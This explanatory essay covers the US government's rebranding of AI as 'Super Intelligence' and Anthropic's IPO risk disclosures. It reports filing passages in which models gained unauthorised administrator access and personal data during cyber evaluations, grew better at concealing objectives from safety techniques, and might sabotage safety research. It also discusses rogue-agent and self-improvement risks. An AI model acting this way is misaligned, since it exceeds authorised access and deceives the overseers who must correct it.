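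On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". Under the order's definition, this includes almost any company with a spam filter. Smalley (2026) explains in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo creates no new legal duties. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable, but prosecutors will want to know what the system had permission to do and how managers learn about incidents. Telling a system to "follow the law" won't be enough on its own to show that a programme works. The advice is useful for companies that run AI agents, and the change of name from AI to SI doesn't affect its usefulness.

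By December 6 the agencies were mostly complying, according to Giella, but not consistently. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their titles. Researchers probably chose these themselves, so the titles show the limited reach of an order to agencies more than they show disobedience.

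### California and Congress

Governor Newsom responded within a day with order N-10-26, signed on September 30, which directs California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The order conflicts with Trump's in wording but not in law, although Giella describes it as a direct contradiction. Trump's order binds federal agencies and Newsom's binds state agencies, so nobody has to disobey either. Keeping the old term also has a practical benefit, because California's agencies enforce SB 53 and other state laws that use it.

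Congress is the bigger obstacle, because only Congress can put Super Intelligence into federal statutes. On December 1, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed on X that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for frontier language models at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't guarantee this alone, but his party takes control of Congress in January, so a bill to rename AI throughout federal law looks unlikely to pass.

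Lieu defended the older meaning of superintelligence but also loosened it. A model close to the threshold would qualify, and he didn't say where that threshold is. Congress could have its own use of "SI", narrower than the agencies' and vaguer than Bostrom's.

### Confusion so far

Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) contains the clearest documented misreading of the term. Written for people who run compliance programmes, it explains super intelligence in the Justice Department's guidance as "the department's term for advanced AI". That is the natural reading of the words, but the department uses the term for all AI. A bank compliance officer who relied on the article could conclude that the guidance doesn't cover a simple credit-scoring model. Because the guidance creates no new duties, this mistake would probably do little harm unless the model's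 use later broke the law and prosecutors asked how the bank had supervised it.

Other readers still seem to need the new term explained. When Smalley quotes the memo's phrase "SI misconduct", the words "artificial intelligence" appear in brackets after "SI".

Trump's term is two capitalised words, while the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one, as Giella explains. The spelling was supposed to help distinguish the two meanings, but the terms sound the same in speech. The headline on Giella's own article also uses the single word for Trump's rebrand. So does the summary of Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, when it describes the term agencies must adopt.

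Giella's article also mixes up the White House force that Clayton leads and the Justice Department's task force. That mistake is weak evidence against the new term, because an "AI Force" and an "AI Task Force" would have been just as easy to confuse.

These harms are small. They show that people misunderstand the official term, but not that the misunderstanding has damaged the debate about AI safety.

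### Harms that remain predictions

The most serious prediction is that a ban on superintelligence will become harder to explain. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the day after Trump's UN speech, and Roll Call described it as drawing a line at "one type of AI". The government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. When Sanders called again in early December for a ban on superintelligence, an opponent could have cited the executive order to claim that the ban would cover even spam filters.

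The accusation would fail in court because the bill has its own definition of superintelligence. It might work better in a campaign advertisement, which has no room for a definition. The bill's sponsors can reduce the risk by describing the machine every time they mention it, for example as "AI that could overpower the people in charge of it". This is longer than "superintelligence", and the loss of a short name is their main loss.

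Pollsters could test whether the renaming confuses the public by repeating the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence and giving only half the respondents a one-sentence definition first. If the two halves gave similar answers, the order would have done little harm to public understanding. If support for a prohibition were much lower without the definition, those respondents would probably be thinking of the AI they already use. Pollsters would also need to compare the results with the 2025 answers, because some people were presumably confused before Trump said anything, perhaps by Meta's use of the word.

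Lawyers mostly expect the new term to create paperwork. The law firm Wiley warns that federal wording may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' own policies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary AI standards, has said it is updating its communications to include the term. Super Intelligence shares its initials with the metric system, which has been officially abbreviated as SI since 1960 and for which NIST publishes the American guide.

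Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI, expects organisations to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. For example, suppose a federal agency's supplier questionnaire asks a small software firm whether its product contains SI. The firm uses a basic fraud detector but assumes that SI means something superhuman, so it answers no in good faith. That answer is false under the order's definition, and an agency that collects enough such answers won't know where it is using AI. This could matter more for safety than the slogans, because regulators can't supervise systems they don't know about.

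The State Department's cable could cause similar trouble abroad because it covers speeches. An American diplomat who offers to discuss "the risks of Super Intelligence" might mean biased hiring software or human extinction, and a Chinese translator would have to choose between the words for AI and for a machine that surpasses humanity. Kratsios has told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation. An ambiguous term makes it harder for other countries to tell whether he was also ruling out a body limited to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023.

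The Pentagon may be the first to have trouble with the new vocabulary. Its steering committee on future AI still owes Congress a report on systems that could approach or achieve AGI. Trump's order replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" but does not replace "AGI". If officials follow the order literally, they will have to explain to Congress when Super Intelligence might become as capable as a human.

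## What investors were told: from pitch decks to Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". AI companies had made startling claims to investors for years, but mostly in private documents or on stage, where loose wording carried little risk. A prospectus carries more risk because buyers can sue over its wording.

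### Pitches and notices

Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI advised investors in its for-profit arm to think of their money as something like a donation, because it may be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI didn't explain in the notice how AGI would change the role of money, or how an investor would know that AGI had arrived. The suggestion that AGI might make profits meaningless also fits badly with OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly treated about $100 billion in profits as evidence of AGI.

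In a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, which would take about 10^25 operations to train. It expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy, and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Nobody has a scale on which one model is ten times as capable as another. The prediction that the leaders would become impossible to catch is easier to test, and Meta evidently didn't believe it, since it expected to spend at least $135 billion in 2026 while trailing. The prediction makes most sense if strong models help to build better ones, so that a lead keeps growing. If that is what Anthropic meant, it was using Good's intelligence explosion as a reason to invest early.

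Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted in October 2023 that within ten years AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined. By June 2024 he was telling shareholders that AGI would be at most about ten times as smart as one person. He now reserved the higher standard for "artificial super intelligence", which he said would be 10,000 times as smart as a person and arrive within ten years. In October 2024 he estimated that building it would take $9 trillion and 200 million chips.

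Accountants can count the dollars and the chips, but no test exists on which a person scores 1 and a machine could score 10,000. Son could have said 1,000 or 100,000, and nobody could have proved him wrong. He also greatly lowered his standard for AGI in under a year, and anyone who had invested because of the earlier standard had no way to object.

### What liability changes

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a form, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Most of the S-1 is the prospectus, a description of the business for potential investors. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, when it had to tell investors what could go wrong for them. Today, the "risk factors" section covers this.

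If a company gets an important fact wrong in this document, or misleads by leaving one out, the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue for their losses. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though they generally would after a private sale. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show they checked carefully. American law protects many honest forecasts by companies already on the stock market, but not forecasts made in a first sale of shares.

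The SEC doesn't vouch for the claims in Anthropic's prospectus. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Any real test of those claims would come in court, and probably only if the shares fell.

Buyers can recover at most what the shares first sold for. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which caps total recovery at about $81 billion, though settlements are usually a small fraction of that. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. American law therefore gives Anthropic a much stronger reason to be accurate with its shareholders than with everyone else.

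The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about existential risk used to have unusually little downside for Anthropic because it made the company look more careful than its rivals, but that a prospectus is different because managers can be held liable for what it says. This is only half right, because liability punishes a company for leaving out a risk but almost never for a warning that proves too gloomy. Buyers whose shares did well have no losses to claim. Lawyers can therefore add warnings freely, so finding one in a prospectus is weak evidence that managers think the event is likely.

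Liability has more effect on descriptions of the present and the past than on predictions. American courts have let shareholders sue companies for presenting something as only a possibility when it had already happened, as Facebook's shareholders did over the misuse of user data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Liability also makes boasting riskier, since disappointed buyers can cite the boast in a lawsuit.

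### One sentence about humanity

In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Within weeks, The Straits Times reported the key phrase in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), published on September 29, almost a month before the public filing.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) has the fullest quotation. Anthropic discussed concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight pose these risks, particularly if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It acknowledged that the concern exists even "within our organization", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

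Anthropic reports a concern here without quite saying that it believes it, though it is unusually frank in admitting that its own staff share the concern. It doesn't say who might misuse AI or allow it a high degree of autonomy. The autonomy condition is the oddest, because AI companies now sell autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a web essay from earlier in 2026, describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The prospectus therefore presents a selling point of the current product as a factor that makes extinction more likely, although "a high degree" could mean much more autonomy than these agents have.

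The phrase also combines two kinds of risk that investors should treat very differently. If there is a 5% chance that an accident ruins Anthropic but leaves the rest of the economy intact, an $83 share is worth roughly $4 less, and a cautious buyer can choose another company. Choosing another company doesn't protect the buyer from a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, because all shares would then be worthless. An investor who fully believes the extinction warning could therefore still pay full price.

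The extinction warning did not seem to deter investors. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The next day the company sold 980 million shares at a price above that range. Buyers may still have believed the warning, since they had no financial reason to price in extinction.

### Which words Anthropic used

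Anthropic's legal purpose, printed on the cover of both versions, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for "the long-term benefit ...". OpenAI's mission depends on AGI, but Anthropic's founders avoided that term and "powerful AI", which Amodei prefers in his essays. "Advanced AI" is vaguer than either, and the cover doesn't define it, but it clearly includes today's models. The duty therefore applies now, and nobody has to declare that a threshold has been reached.

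"Responsible" is the harder word in that clause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with this stated purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so someone harmed by an irresponsible AI system couldn't sue under the clause.

"Frontier" appears in its everyday sense of the leading companies and their models. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI", including a rival's, could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This loose usage does no harm here, because a shareholder doesn't need to know whether the rival's model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The most alarming passages that Ortutay, Nolan and others quote mention "advanced" or "frontier" AI and "misaligned" systems, but not AGI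 or superintelligence. That makes them easier to defend, because a misaligned system can do damage without being better than people at nearly everything.

### Extreme warnings or mild ones

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called Anthropic's the "wildest IPO risk factors in history" and found that no other company in modern times had gone to such existential extremes. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus and 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages.

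The section's length is poor evidence of how extreme its warnings are. Much of it covers ordinary risks such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres. Quantinuum's section is more than three times as long as Meta's, though quantum computers are not widely seen as a threat to humanity. In a sardonic blog post, *Anthropic's IPO statement*, Carpenter (2026) counts 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the document, but some refer to harm to Anthropic. For example, Nolan quotes a warning of "significant reputational harm" from the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

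In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as an attempt to sound normal. He argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine engineering matter. He concludes that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

Mills compares Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful to someone worried about safety.

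| Subject | What Anthropic or its staff said elsewhere | Wording for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put it above 10% within a decade | "Catastrophic or existential risks", with no probability |
| Rogue agents | In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", with no date |
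| AI doing AI research | In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote "We are not there yet" about full self-improvement, and dated it "20XX?" | The company may "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration |

The prospectus is vaguer about extinction and rogue agents than the public statements are. A fair defence is that the percentages senior staff have given are personal guesses, and a company that printed one would have to explain how it got the number. But Anthropic could have told investors, as a plain fact, that senior staff had published these estimates, and given the range.

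Mowshowitz goes a little too far in calling the treatment of alignment prosaic, because engineers in most industries don't have to worry that a product is hiding something from its testers. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

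### Self-improvement as a business plan

Recursive self-improvement is the exception in the table, apparently because it matters to the business. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and used "closing the loop" for the point where models build and train models themselves. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, closing the loop is the core business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there.

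On November 2, a week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning that its internal estimates and expectations for future models showed it may "imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The policy is the company's own set of safety rules, and meeting the definition would trigger extra precautions.

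An October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration precisely, as two average years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in a single year. It measured progress by growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year on average, so two years of progress would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The company has since rewritten the policy, so this may not be the standard it expects to meet.

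The essay's definition measures independence and the policy's measures speed, so a company could meet one without the other. If models did 99% of the research at four times the old pace while one person approved every training run, Anthropic would probably meet its policy's definition but not have recursive self-improvement as the essay defines it. If a model took three years to build a slightly better successor with no help, only the essay's definition would be met. A government worried about a runaway lead should care more about speed. Someone worried about loss of control should care about both, because a person approving training runs at that faster pace may not understand what they are approving.

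Three days after the new warning appeared, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. A company whose own figures pointed the same way would have taken a serious legal risk by leaving the matter out of its prospectus. Concern about liability may well be why the prospectus includes the warning, which is its most informative sentence.

However, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make this claim. In the forum post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) cautions that a company about to sell shares benefits from showing acceleration, and that Anthropic didn't let METR publish many of the important data points. The sentence that warns readers worried about safety also appeals to investors who want growth, and outsiders can check it only as far as Anthropic allows.

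The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of being two-faced. It contrasts Amodei's public view that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all" with the filing's statement that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, and with the 2023 pitch deck's promise of a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The deck is weaker evidence than the institute suggests. TechCrunch connected the phrase with constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, which is very different from designing a successor.

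Amodei's "if at all" contrasts with the filing. Anthropic could answer that it wants the whole industry to slow down but would lose its influence if it slowed down alone, which is roughly how Mowshowitz reads the S-1. That position is coherent, but a reader of Amodei's phrase would not guess that the company expects to fail without it.

### What a mission statement leaves out

In the S-1, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These passages are far more exact than the sentence about "the long-term benefit of humanity",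 which gives the public no information about what has already gone wrong. One would expect this exactness from rules that punish companies for describing past events as possibilities.

Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model could damage the work meant to catch it, because the company's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". A flaw could pass from one generation to the next, "compounding across successive versions of Claude models", in a passage that Carpenter quotes. The company added that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". Sixty-one years after Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to help people keep it under control, Anthropic was warning shareholders about the risks if that help is unreliable.

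The financial pages of the prospectus also matter for safety. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17 billion, though the payments are spread over many years and revenue has been growing fast. According to Mills, some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could set off defaults elsewhere. A long voluntary pause would therefore be much more expensive than a reader might expect from a promise to put safety first.

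Mills expects pressure from shareholders to clash with safety commitments, but the voting rules make that pressure less direct. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to speed up or slow down. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

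The prospectus has a built-in bias, because it counts something as a risk only if it could cost shareholders money. Chakravorti complains that overreliance on AI gets one passing mention and the loss of human skills gets none. For the same reason, it lists strict regulation as a danger alongside rogue AI, although for someone worried about extinction, strict regulation after a near miss might be the best outcome available. Anthropic even lists its own frankness as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which could give the company a reason to say less in future.

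Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering costs to workers and others who own no shares. Public benefit corporations must already report periodically on the people they affect, but he finds that Anthropic's reports describe effort more than results. His proposal would do little without penalties closer to those in securities law. Under such penalties, companies would probably write many pages of defensive warnings but also list incidents more fully.

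OpenAI was preparing its own share sale in September, and Fortune (2026) expected both it and Anthropic to disclose "perhaps existential" risks. Because OpenAI's mission names AGI, its lawyers will have to define the term for buyers or explain why the company can't, a problem Anthropic's lawyers avoided.
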